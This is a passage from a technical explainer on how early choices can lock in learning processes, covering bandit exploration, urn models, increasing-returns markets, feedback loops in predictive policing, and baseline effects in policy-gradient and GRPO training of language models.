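average + √(2 ln t / N),

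where t is the total number of trials so far and N is the number for that option. While the algorithm neglects an option, N stays the same and t keeps rising, so the option's bonus grows without limit and the algorithm eventually returns to it. In the same example, UCB1 would typically try B after about 14 more trials of A. The exploration bonus in tree search works in a similar way.

The bonus has to keep growing. If it were √(η/N) for some fixed η, B's bonus after 20 trials would stay at √(η/20) for as long as the process ignored B. Banihashem and colleagues proved in 2023 that the probability of failure then stays at least on the order of e^(−cη), for some constant c. To avoid this, η has to grow with the logarithm of the time horizon, as it does in UCB1. Not every decision has to be optimistic, because total regret still grows only logarithmically if a small fixed share of decisions,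 chosen at random, use bounds that wide.

### When exploration costs more than it saves

Exploration uses up trials, and over a short period it can lose more reward than it gains. Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 random problems of each size and ran each one 5,000 times. The table gives the average total regret for some of the methods. A formula set the optimistic starting counts from the known horizon and running estimates of each option's value. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far.

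| Method | 2 options, 1,200 rounds | 5 options, 3,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 42.5 | 132 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 23.4 | 113 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 114 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 24.1 |
| Greedy, with tuned optimistic starting counts | 4.11 | 17.2 |

Greedy choice with optimistic starting counts had about a fifth of UCB1's regret in the two-option problems. For any fixed starting counts, its regret would eventually grow in proportion to time, so it does not strictly avoid lock-in. However, lock-in was unlikely enough that accepting the risk added less regret than continued exploration. A developer with a fixed budget might reasonably accept the same risk.

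Purely greedy choice did much worse. With two options, its regret rose from 42.5 to 112 when the horizon increased from 1,200 to 3,200 rounds, almost in proportion. Zhou and colleagues derive an approximate bound on regret that favours purely greedy choice only below a certain horizon. For two options, that horizon is p(1 − p)/Δ² rounds, where p is the value of the better option and Δ is the difference between the two values. This gives 21 rounds for A and B. If A were worth 0.68 instead of 0.60, it would give 525, because choosing the wrong strategy would matter less and telling the two apart would take longer.

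Slivkins and colleagues note that greedy choice can also do well when very many options are nearly optimal. With so many, at least one is likely to avoid an unlucky start.

### When optimism persists

An option can still stay overrated if accurate evidence arrives too late, makes up too little of the feedback, or receives too little weight. In the first version of the running example, the process needed about 40 more trials before it rated A below B. With a budget of 30, it would usually have ended while still using A, a problem that a longer run would fix.

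Biased feedback is more serious, and a little ground truth may not correct it. Suppose half of A's new scores come from an answer key and half from the evaluator that overrates it, and the process averages them. A's score then settles at 0.675, still above B's 0.65. The process would switch to B only if the answer key supplied more than two-thirds of the new scores. Upper confidence bounds would make the process try B, but if the evaluator kept scoring B at 0.65, the new scores would still favour A.

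Retesting can also introduce optimism if the amount of retesting depends on earlier results. Denrell proves that the usual bias reverses when bad results lead to more sampling than good ones. If the learner in the earlier example took ten more samples after a negative average and one more after a positive average, the final average would be too high by 0.141. A developer who reruns failed tests but accepts passes without rerunning them creates the same kind of bias.

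Finally, a process may give new evidence too little weight. Suppose the first new score moves the estimate a quarter of the way towards that score, the second an eighth of the way, the third a sixteenth, and so on. Even if every new score for A were an accurate 0.60, A's estimate would fall from 0.75 only to about 0.69. B would stay at 0.65 and never get another trial. Overrating A causes this lock-in, since B would have won if A's estimate had fallen to its true value. Ordinary averaging avoids the problem because its weights shrink slowly enough for new evidence to eventually outweigh any starting error. A training run may have the same problem if its learning rate falls too quickly.

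## Urn models and increasing returns

A greedy process always picks the option with the highest score. Many training methods instead choose an option at random and then make that option more likely to be chosen again, so an early lead can grow without any comparison of scores. Mathematicians study this feedback with urn models, in which coloured balls represent past choices and the proportion of each colour determines how likely it is to be chosen next.

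### The Pólya urn

In the Pólya urn, each drawn ball goes back with an extra ball of the same colour, and each colour's share of the urn converges to a random limit. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the distribution of that limit. If the urn starts with a red balls and b blue ones, red's limiting share has a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(a−1) · (1 − x)^(b−1). If it starts with one ball of each colour, every limiting share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

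The probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains. Starting from one red ball and one blue ball, the sequence red, red, blue has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4, or 1/12, and the sequence blue, red, red has probability 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4, which is also 1/12. By de Finetti's theorem, the draws are therefore statistically indistinguishable from flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Someone who watched only the draws could estimate red's final share more and more precisely, but the estimate would contain no information about red's quality.

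Suppose an early error adds three red balls. If the urn held one ball of each colour, it now holds four red and one blue, and red's long-run share has a Beta(4, 1) distribution. Red's expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability that red ends above half is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. If the urn held fifty balls of each colour, the same three balls raise red's expected share only to 53/103, or about 0.515, and the probability that red ends above half is about 62%.

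Neither shift fades, because the probability that the next ball is red equals red's current share, so the expected share stays the same however long the process runs. Both errors count as lock-in under the strict definition, but one moves the expected outcome by 30 percentage points and the other by 1.5. The size of an early error relative to what is already in the urn matters more here than whether its effect is permanent.

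Friedman's urn changes the rule so that each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and β of the other. If β is above zero, the permanent effect disappears, and red's share converges to one half from any start, even with α = 1,000 and β = 1. But convergence can be very slow. When α is more than three times β, the gap between red's share and one half shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(α+β)), where n is the number of draws. With α = 9 and β = 1, halving the gap takes 32 times as many draws. With α = 1,000 and β = 1, it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many, so the correction would never happen in practice.

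### Stable and unstable shares

In 1980, Hill, Lane and Sudderth generalised the model by letting the probability of adding a red ball be any function f(x) of red's current share x. This is the urn function. If the urn holds n balls, the expected change in red's share at the next step is

(f(x) − x) / (n + 1).

The share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where it is below. Because of the division by n + 1, the same drift moves the share less as the urn fills. Each doubling of the urn produces roughly the same movement, so a correction that takes 1,000 steps in an urn of 1,000 balls takes about a million steps in an urn of a million balls.

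For a continuous urn function, the share converges with probability one to a fixed point, meaning a value p with f(p) = p. A fixed point is stable if the share tends to rise when it is just below p and fall when it is just above. Hill, Lane and Sudderth proved that the share has a positive probability of converging to a stable point if it can get near that point. Near an unstable fixed point, the drift, or average movement of the share, is away from p, and the probability of convergence is zero. Pemantle explains that random draws keep pushing the share about 1/√n away from p, and each time there is some chance that the drift keeps it from returning. If the graph of f touches the diagonal without crossing it, the share can converge to that point only if the drift towards it is weak enough.

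In 1983, Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski extended the model to any finite number of colours. They proved that, under stronger conditions, the shares converge to a single point if that point attracts them from everywhere.

Under these theorems, whether lock-in can occur depends on the shape of f. Early draws cannot affect the final share if f has only one fixed point and it is stable, but they can determine which point the process reaches if f has several stable fixed points. In the Pólya urn, f(x) = x, so every share is a fixed point and the share has no tendency to return to any of them after a draw moves it.

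If each new ball takes the majority colour among three balls drawn with replacement, the probability that it is red is f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, where x is the current share of red balls. This probability is below x when red is in the minority and above x when red is in the majority, so an even split is unstable and one colour's share always goes to 1.

This changes when customers sometimes go against the majority. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2026) discusses a model of product adoption in which each customer asks three earlier customers, then follows their majority with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. Below p = 5/6, the only stable market share is one half. Above 5/6, one half becomes unstable and two stable shares appear, one on each side of it. At p = 0.9 they are about 15% and 85%, so one product keeps a large lead but the other survives. At p = 0.8 the early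 customers have no permanent effect, but the total number of customers must grow about 1,000-fold for the remaining imbalance to halve.

Another of Franchini's examples is a growing memory in which some stored items are wrong, and wrong items make further errors more likely. If a share x of the memory is wrong, the next candidate item is wrong with probability 0.08 + 0.75x. With no filter, the wrong share converges to 32%. A filter that accepts 20% of wrong candidates and 90% of correct ones lowers this to about 2.3%. In both cases there is only one stable share, so a memory that starts with many wrong items ends up with the same wrong share as one that starts with none. The filter also speeds up recovery. Near the stable share, the memory has to grow about 2.4-fold to halve its distance from that share, compared with 16-fold without the filter. The model is hypothetical, but it shows that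 an imperfect evaluator can undo early errors if it rejects wrong items more often than correct ones.

### Faster-than-linear reinforcement

In the Pólya urn, a colour's weight in the next draw is proportional to its number of balls. In a more general version, a colour with k balls has weight k^q. The shares even out if q is below 1, but one colour eventually gets every draw if q is above 1.

With q = 2 and one ball of each colour, the first draw is red with probability 1/2. As long as every draw is red, the probability that the next is red rises to 4/5, then 9/10, then 16/17, and so on. The probability that every draw is red is the infinite product of k²/(k² + 1) over k ≥ 1, which equals π/sinh(π), or about 0.27. The probability that every draw is blue is the same, so in more than half of all runs, every draw has the same colour. In the linear urn, the corresponding factors are 1/2, 2/3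 and 3/4, and the probability that the first n draws are all red is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows.

Pemantle describes an argument by Herman Rubin that explains the difference. It gives each colour its own clock, with an average wait of 1/k^q for the next ring when the colour has k balls. The colour whose clock rings next gets the next ball. With q = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to infinity, so both clocks ring forever and both colours keep getting draws. With q = 2, the waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so each clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. One clock gets through its infinitely many rings when the other has rung only finitely many times, so from some point on its colour gets every draw.

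Faster-than-linear reinforcement also makes large urns more sensitive to small additions. In the linear urn, adding three red balls to fifty of each colour raises red's expected final share from 0.5 to 0.515. With q = 2, the same addition raises it to about 0.70, because red ends up with essentially all the balls in about 70% of runs and almost none in the rest.

### Competing technologies

Economists use the same mathematics for markets with increasing returns, in which a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. According to *W. Brian Arthur*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of the economist, Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to whichever firm got a good start. That left open which firm would win, so Arthur modeled the market's growth as a random process.

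*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes two technologies, here called X and Y, whose customers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer X and half Y, but each technology gains value with every earlier adopter. Suppose a customer's natural preference is worth 9.5 units and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit. A customer who prefers Y will then choose X once X leads by ten adopters, and vice versa.

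The lead is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability until either technology leads by ten. All later customers then choose that technology, so its lead only grows. These two thresholds are absorbing barriers, because the process cannot come back from them. It reaches one of them after 100 customers on average. A head start of three customers raises X's chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

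If earlier adopters added no value to a technology, there would be no barriers, and both market shares would converge to one half whatever the first customers did. The same happens if adopters make a technology less attractive, for example by crowding it. Arthur's 1983 working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* calls sensitivity to small events non-ergodicity.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another example of Arthur's, all customers have the same tastes. X is worth 10 to its first adopter, and its value rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters. Y starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The first customer chooses X, which makes X more valuable, and everyone follows. After 100 adoptions X is worth 20, whereas Y would have been worth 34 after the same number.

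Liebowitz and Margolis object that such losses should be rare if anybody can foresee them, because preventing them is profitable. In Arthur's example, an owner of Y could subsidise its first 20 customers at a total cost of about 63 units, after which Y would win without help. They therefore expect few real cases in which an inferior option wins and somebody could have fixed the problem at a reasonable cost. They also dispute the standard examples. It is unclear whether other keyboard layouts are much better than QWERTY, and the VHS videotape format may have beaten Betamax because its tapes could record for longer.

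Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works best when a technology has an owner who knows that it is better. Without an owner, there may be nobody who can recover the cost of subsidizing its adoption. Arthur also found that rational expectations about later customers' choices can strengthen lock-in, because people who expect X to win have a reason to adopt it before its lead justifies doing so. And if nobody has tested Y enough to know its value, no investor can see the profit in backing it. Liebowitz and Margolis would class that outcome as regrettable but not an error. A developer training a model still loses accuracy in that case and, unlike a market, can often go back to an earlier version and test the neglected option.

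The historical dispute is hard to settle because each market developed only once, but experiments can run the same choice several times with different starting conditions. Franchini describes a study by van de Rijt in which participants answered seven questions after seeing how many others had chosen each answer. In one condition, with about 3,500 participants, the displayed counts gave one answer an artificial initial lead of roughly 110 to 10. A less appealing answer could lose this lead even though popularity influenced participants.

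Influence produces lock-in only if it makes the urn function, which gives the probability of choosing an answer at each displayed share, cross the diagonal at more than one stable point. Suppose this probability is 0.2 + 0.4x, where x is the displayed share. Popularity helps, but at a share of 92% the next participant chooses the answer only 57% of the time. The share therefore falls, and it converges to one third from any starting share.

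In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) describe one way a worse option can keep its lead. They propose that the probability of choosing an option jumps when it becomes the more popular of two, even by a tiny margin. Suppose 45% of people would choose the worse option if both were equally popular. If a bare majority raises that to 52%, the worse option's share has a positive probability of staying above one half forever. If it raises that only to 48%, the share eventually falls back below one half. The published version (2026) reanalyses three experiments on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste, and finds that marginal majorities could substantially influence people's choices. When a model is trained on a majority vote among its own answers, the jump is even sharper, because only the leading answer is rewarded.

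### When the better option wins anyway

Self-reinforcement does not by itself favour the early leader. In the running example, strategy A is worth 0.60 and strategy B 0.70. Suppose a process picks a strategy with probability proportional to its number of balls, and adds a ball for that strategy only when an answer key confirms that it succeeded. This is a Pólya urn in which a strategy's expected reinforcement per pick is proportional to its true payoff.

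If A's share is x, the next added ball belongs to A with probability

0.60x / (0.60x + 0.70(1 − x)).

This is below x for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the drift always favours B. A theorem from Pemantle covers this case. In the long run, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power 6/7 (0.60/0.70), so A's share goes to zero. B wins with probability one from any starting counts that include at least one B ball.

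The result depends on B continuing to get trials. Linear reinforcement guarantees this, because both of Rubin's clocks ring infinitely often. A greedy process may abandon B after bad luck. B can also lose if weights are proportional to payoff times the square of the count. A's share then has an unstable equilibrium at 0.70/1.30, or about 54%. If A's share rises well above that, A will probably take over, however accurately it is scored against the answer key.

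Even in the linear urn, B can take a very long time to overtake A. The ratio of A's count to B's halves only when B's count has grown 128-fold. Suppose a flawed evaluator has given A 400 balls and B 100 before the answer key replaces it. On the average path, B catches up when each has about 1.6 million balls, after roughly five million trials. Under the strict definition this is slow correction, not lock-in, but few training runs would last long enough to show the difference.

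The feedback must also be accurate. If the evaluator kept rewarding A at a rate of 0.75 and B at 0.65, the same theorem would guarantee that A wins. In the long run, reinforcement in proportion to payoff selects whatever the evaluator rates highest, which is good only if the ratings are in the right order.

### Predictive policing

Software that sends police to places with many recorded crimes has a similar feedback loop, because patrols produce some of the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Each ball represents a recorded incident in one of two areas. A single officer visits one area each day, with a probability equal to that area's share of the balls. If the officer discovers a crime, the area gets another ball.

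If crime is equally common in both areas, this is a slower Pólya urn, since most visits may add nothing. The long-run share of patrols is random, and its distribution depends on the historical records. If one area starts with four records and the other with one, the first will receive 80% of patrols on average, with no tendency to move toward an equal split.

If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. This follows from the same theorem that lets strategy B win. A developer wants the better strategy to take over, but Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, which would mean a split of 48% and 52%. This failure is not lock-in, because the early records do not affect which area eventually gets all the patrols. They can still affect patrols for a very long time. With rates this close, halving the ratio of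 the first area's count to the second's takes about 2,000 times as many records.

The researchers also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California. They compared the area that had the most recorded drug crime to the area that had the second most, and then to a randomly chosen area. They used historical records to set the starting balls and took estimates of the true number of daily drug-use incidents from public health data. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. They ran each version 1,000 times, simulating 1,000 days each time.

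| | Highest area vs second-highest | Highest area vs random area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting records | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated daily incidents | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Correct patrol share for highest area | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Long-run share, patrol discoveries only | 100% | 100% |
| Long-run share, residents' reports weighted equally | 59.9% | 65.9% |

The figures in the last row come from applying the paper's formula to these rates. Reports from residents reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. As Ensign and colleagues stress, reports do not remove the error entirely, but in this example they bring it down to three to five percentage points. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

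Their correction works by discarding some of the discoveries. After an officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other area. Let x be the first area's share of balls, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two crime rates. The probabilities of adding a ball are then

first area: x · λ₁ · (1 − x) and second area: (1 − x) · λ₂ · x.

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so the added balls always have the ratio λ₁ to λ₂. The urn function is constant at λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is its only fixed point. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the program discards 90% of the discoveries there and 10% of those in the other. Statisticians get the same effect when they weight each observation by the inverse of its selection probability.

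In the urn simulations, the corrected shares appeared to converge to the right values. The researchers then tested the filter on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system, without altering its internals. They ran each version 300 times, with each run covering a simulated year. Without the filter, predictions varied widely between runs and did not converge to the correct ratio. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

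The correction works only if the neglected area receives some visits. If its share of patrols is 0.1%, the officer goes there about once in 1,000 days, and the program has very little data to learn from. The correction also assumes that an officer who visits an area discovers crime at the true rate. If officers notice a larger fraction of the crime in one area than in the other, the process converges to the wrong shares wherever it starts, which is a persistent bias.

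### From urns to model training

An urn corresponds most closely to a training loop in which developers sample answers from a model, add the accepted ones to a dataset and retrain on the whole dataset. If the retrained model uses each strategy as often as it occurs in the data, the two correspond as follows.

| Urn | Training loop |
| --- | --- |
| Colour | A type of answer, such as one that uses strategy A |
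| Share of a colour | The policy's probability of using that strategy |
| Draw | Sampling an answer |
| Added balls | The training signal after the evaluator scores the answer |
| Added balls divided by total balls | Step size |

If the evaluator accepts everything, the loop behaves like a Pólya urn. If the evaluator accepts only correct answers, reinforcement is proportional to payoff and the better strategy eventually wins. Sampling settings can make reinforcement faster than linear. For example, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours likely answers. When answers are a single token, it makes the chance of each answer proportional to the square of its ordinary probability. Training repeatedly on these samples gives the urn function with q = 2.

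The analogy most often goes wrong on step size, because an urn's steps shrink as it fills, whereas developers choose a learning rate. Pemantle states a theorem for urns in which the number of added balls changes over time but does not depend on the colour. In these urns, one colour's share goes to 1 with certainty exactly when the squares of the relative step sizes add up to infinity. In the Pólya urn the steps are about 1/n and their squares have a finite sum, so both colours usually remain. If the steps stay constant, the squares add up to infinity and one colour takes over by chance, even though neither is better.

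For example, suppose two equally good strategies each supply half of an initial set of 100 answers, and every round samples 100 new ones. Let x be one strategy's share of the training answers, so that x(1 − x) measures diversity. If developers train each model only on the latest 100 answers, the expected value of x(1 − x) falls by 1% per round, halving after 69 rounds and eventually approaching zero. If they also keep all the earlier answers, it falls by less than 1% in total over any number of rounds.

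Steps can also shrink too fast, as in the earlier example where A's estimate never fell as far as B's. The classical conditions for this kind of learning therefore require the steps to add up to infinity, so that evidence can overcome any starting point, and their squares to have a finite sum, so that noise dies out. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, but if the urn function has two stable points, the process can still converge to the worse one.

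Updates also differ. An urn of this kind only gains balls, while reinforcement learning can directly reduce the probability of a bad answer. Adding a red ball affects blue only by lowering its share, but updating a neural network can also change the network's answers to unrelated questions. Two networks that currently use A equally often may respond differently to the same new example, so A's share alone does not determine what happens next. In policy-gradient training, the change in a strategy's probability depends on its current probability, so even exactly correct rewards need not produce linear reinforcement.

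## How policy-gradient training commits to early samples

Policy-gradient methods sample answers from a model, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After sampling an answer a, the simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the parameters by

α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a).

Here α is the step size, r is the answer's reward, and b is the baseline. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that increases the answer's log probability fastest. The update makes the answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

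The baseline b doesn't change the average update, as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Averaged over all answers, the term containing b is −αb times the sum of π(a) · ∇ log π(a). That sum equals the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

But training updates the model on individual samples, not the average. Suppose a model uses strategies A and B equally often, and every sample returns the strategy's exact value, 0.60 or 0.70. The table gives the change in the log-odds of B, divided by α.

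| Baseline | After sampling A | After sampling B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.300 | +0.350 | +0.025 |
| 0.65 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| 1 | +0.200 | −0.150 | +0.025 |

With a baseline of 0, the model becomes more likely to repeat whichever strategy it has just tried, and with a baseline of 1 it becomes less likely to. A baseline of 0.65 lies between the values of the two strategies, so every sample moves the model towards B, which has the higher value.

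The reward r and the baseline b enter the update only through their difference, r − b, so overrating the sampled answer and setting the baseline too high have opposite effects. An evaluator that overrates every answer by 0.5 has the same effect as a baseline that is 0.5 too low, and both reinforce almost any answer the model samples. When the baseline is too high, ordinary answers fall below it and the update pushes the model towards other answers, much as optimistic starting counts push a greedy algorithm to try other options.

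### How luck can decide the outcome

Early luck matters most with natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in the parameters. In a softmax policy, each option has a parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Natural policy gradient adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the sampled option's parameter, so updates stay large even when the policy is nearly deterministic.

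Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this method on a two-armed bandit whose arms always give rewards of 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even a reward of 0 was above it. They ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the zero-reward arm, from the smallest step size to the largest. The rewards were correct throughout, so runs with the same step size differed only in which arms they happened to sample. An evaluator that adds 1 to every true reward produces the same updates with no baseline.

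They also proved that, with any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size, the learner has a positive probability of choosing the worse arm forever. For example, take a baseline of −1, a step size of 0.5 and an even start. If every draw so far has been the worse arm, its probability on successive draws is 50%, 73%, 84%, 91%, 94% and so on. The product of this infinite sequence, which is the probability of never drawing the better arm, is about 0.24. As in the faster-than-linear urn, the probabilities approach 1 so quickly that an unbroken run can last forever.

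Less noisy updates don't necessarily prevent this. In a second experiment, the arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Chung and colleagues computed the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which give the same variance as each other. They plotted 15 runs for each baseline. With the lower baseline, policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some ended on the arm worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on that arm, but all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm.

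The minimum-variance baseline can fail because it is sometimes below 0.7, and drawing the second-best arm then makes that arm more likely. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best arm more likely after every draw, which guarantees success, but choosing one requires knowing roughly the rewards of the two best arms.

The same pattern appeared in a multi-step task, where an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach the best of three goals. With the lowest baseline, the agent ended up with a policy that never reached any goal in time. Agents trained with higher baselines earned more reward but did not fully converge to the best policy.

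### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this tendency into a number. Suppose that, by chance, an algorithm samples option a at every step, and let π_t(a) be the option's probability after t steps. The committal rate is the largest k for which

t^k · (1 − π_t(a))

stays bounded as t grows (strictly, the supremum of such k). If the other options' combined probability falls as 1/t², the rate is 2. If that probability falls exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it doesn't approach zero, the rate is 0.

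Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is certain to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse option. The probability of sampling a worse option a at every step is the product of its probabilities π_t(a). That product stays above zero when the shortfalls 1 − π_t(a) have a finite sum, as they do if they shrink like 1/t² but not if they shrink like 1/t.

Natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite committal rate, so it fails the condition. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates meets it with a rate of 0. Natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward also has a rate of 0, but it makes every option it samples less likely and never settles on one.

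Later proofs confirmed that the ordinary method finds the best option. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) established this for constant learning rates, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to any constant rate, however large. So by the strict definition, early luck does not lock this method in, at least on simple bandits.

Recovery can still take a very long time. The table shows how many updates B needs to reach a probability of 50% if the model follows the exact average update with a step size of 0.1.

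| B's starting probability | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,800 | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 101,000 | about 690 |

The ordinary method is slow because a strategy's average update is proportional to its probability. The natural method is much better with exact updates, but with sampled updates it can fail permanently. Mei and colleagues proved that a broad class of algorithms cannot avoid a trade-off of this kind. If the committal rate is the same for the best option and at least one worse option, an algorithm cannot both be certain to succeed and have a chance of converging faster than 1/t.

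One suggested reason why popular reinforcement learning methods are sensitive to the random seed is that they commit to early samples. One remedy is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. If each run fails 22% of the time, three independent runs all fail about 1% of the time. However, choosing the best run requires an accurate evaluator, and the proofs about committal rates assume noiseless rewards.

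Larger steps are risky for the ordinary method too. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves low regret only for learning rates that are small relative to the square of the gap between the two best options. All else being equal, halving this gap means cutting the learning rate to a quarter. A developer who doesn't know the gap can't tell in advance which learning rates are safe.

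### A baseline that rises with the policy

A fixed baseline can become too low as the model improves. The value baseline avoids this by using the policy's current expected reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with this baseline and a suitable step size, natural policy gradient reaches the best option with probability one, even with noisy rewards. The expected shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

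The value baseline removes most of the reward for repetition. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.60, option B gives 0.70, and the model chooses A 99% of the time and B otherwise. The baseline is the model's expected reward, 0.601. Another sample of A falls slightly below this baseline and makes A less likely, while a sample of B is well above it. If the dominant option is better than the alternatives, its reward is above the baseline, but the difference shrinks to zero as the policy becomes certain. The baseline lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. The variance of the updates remains unbounded, so noise reduction can't explain the improvement.

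Even with this guarantee, learning can be slow. In one simulation with 20 options, the best was worth about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, and the policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best. Individual rewards for the best option were about 3 above or below its true value. The policy took about 8 million updates to escape the second-best option. The proof also assumes access to two quantities that real training has to estimate: the policy's true expected reward and, in the step-size formula for noisy rewards, the sampled option's true value.

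### Sampling from a different policy

These failures occur because the policy being trained also chooses the samples. Chung and colleagues propose sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every option, and multiplying each update by the ratio of the option's probabilities under the trained and sampling policies. This correction, called importance sampling, keeps the average update unchanged. They prove that natural policy gradient then converges to a unique best option with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest sampling probability falls more slowly than 1/√t.

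In the running example, choosing a strategy at random for 10% of samples would give B at least a 5% chance each time, however strongly the model preferred A. This is easy with two named strategies, but a language model has a vast number of possible answers, and nearly all random ones are nonsense. Off-policy training of language models often reuses answers from an older version of the model instead, and those may not include the neglected strategy either.

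Without the correction, the baseline also changes the average update. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a negative baseline pulls the policy towards the distribution that produced the samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets lowering the baseline in this setting as pessimism, because it is equivalent to training against the worst reward model that still fits the data. A lower baseline can be the cautious choice with old data, even though it encourages the model to commit too early when it trains on its own fresh samples.

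### From bandits to language models

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's reward r becomes

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO's group mean estimates the value baseline, so GRPO has a version of the safeguard that natural policy gradient needs. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO, because the mean comes from a few samples and updates for one question affect answers to others. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. If 24 of 32 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.58, but if only one is correct, it gets 5.57. The larger weight helps the model learn from a breakthrough, but a single false positive from the evaluator gets the same weight.

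No baseline can distinguish between strategies that earn the same reward. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a small softmax policy with GRPO on 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, a single one came to dominate in each of the five runs. One output dominated three runs, and the other two dominated one run each. When the starting probabilities were unequal, even in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the correct output that started with the highest probability dominated every time. The runs lost diversity, but the policy's total probability of a correct answer stayed high.

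Lochab and colleagues call the loss of an answer irreversible once its probability falls far below one over the group size. In groups of 32, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in about 3% of groups, so recovery is possible but unlikely in a short run. GRPO also makes no update when all answers in a group are correct, which slows the collapse on questions the model has mastered.

The starting model may matter more than luck in early samples, as it did in the runs with unequal probabilities. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on known mixtures of data and then applied reinforcement learning. The models consistently converged on one dominant style of output from their pretraining data, and models of different sizes converged on different styles.

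Experiments on large models confirm that the baseline affects how quickly a policy narrows. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and varied the weight on failures relative to successes. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Entropy collapsed when successes had more weight and rose when failures did, but too much weight on failures blocked learning. They recommend equal total weight on both, with extra weight on failures only if entropy collapses.

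The explanation is only partly the same as in bandits. In a two-armed bandit, making one arm less likely always makes the other more likely. When an update makes a sampled token less likely in a language model, the freed probability goes to the other tokens. Decugis and colleagues argue that Adam, the standard optimiser, noticeably boosts even implausible tokens because it rescales small gradients. Most of the freed probability may therefore go to nonsense tokens.

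Entropy is also an unreliable sign of lock-in. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a stronger entropy bonus prevented collapse and improved test accuracy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy's relation to performance depends heavily on the task, and in the experiments by Decugis and colleagues, outputs were less diverse when entropy was higher. These large-model studies changed the training method, not just the early samples, so they can't establish that a few lucky early samples would commit a large model to a worse strategy.

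*One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) is closer to the running example because it gives different strategies different baselines. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem with each of four strategies. One version lowered the baseline for strategies that did better than the group average, which reinforced them more, and raised it for the others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over four competition benchmarks.

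| Training method | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary GRPO, without assigned strategies | 52.0 |
| Assigned strategies, shared baseline | 50.0 |
| Baselines shifted by 0.3 of the difference | 53.7 |
| Baselines shifted by 0.7 of the difference | 47.0 |

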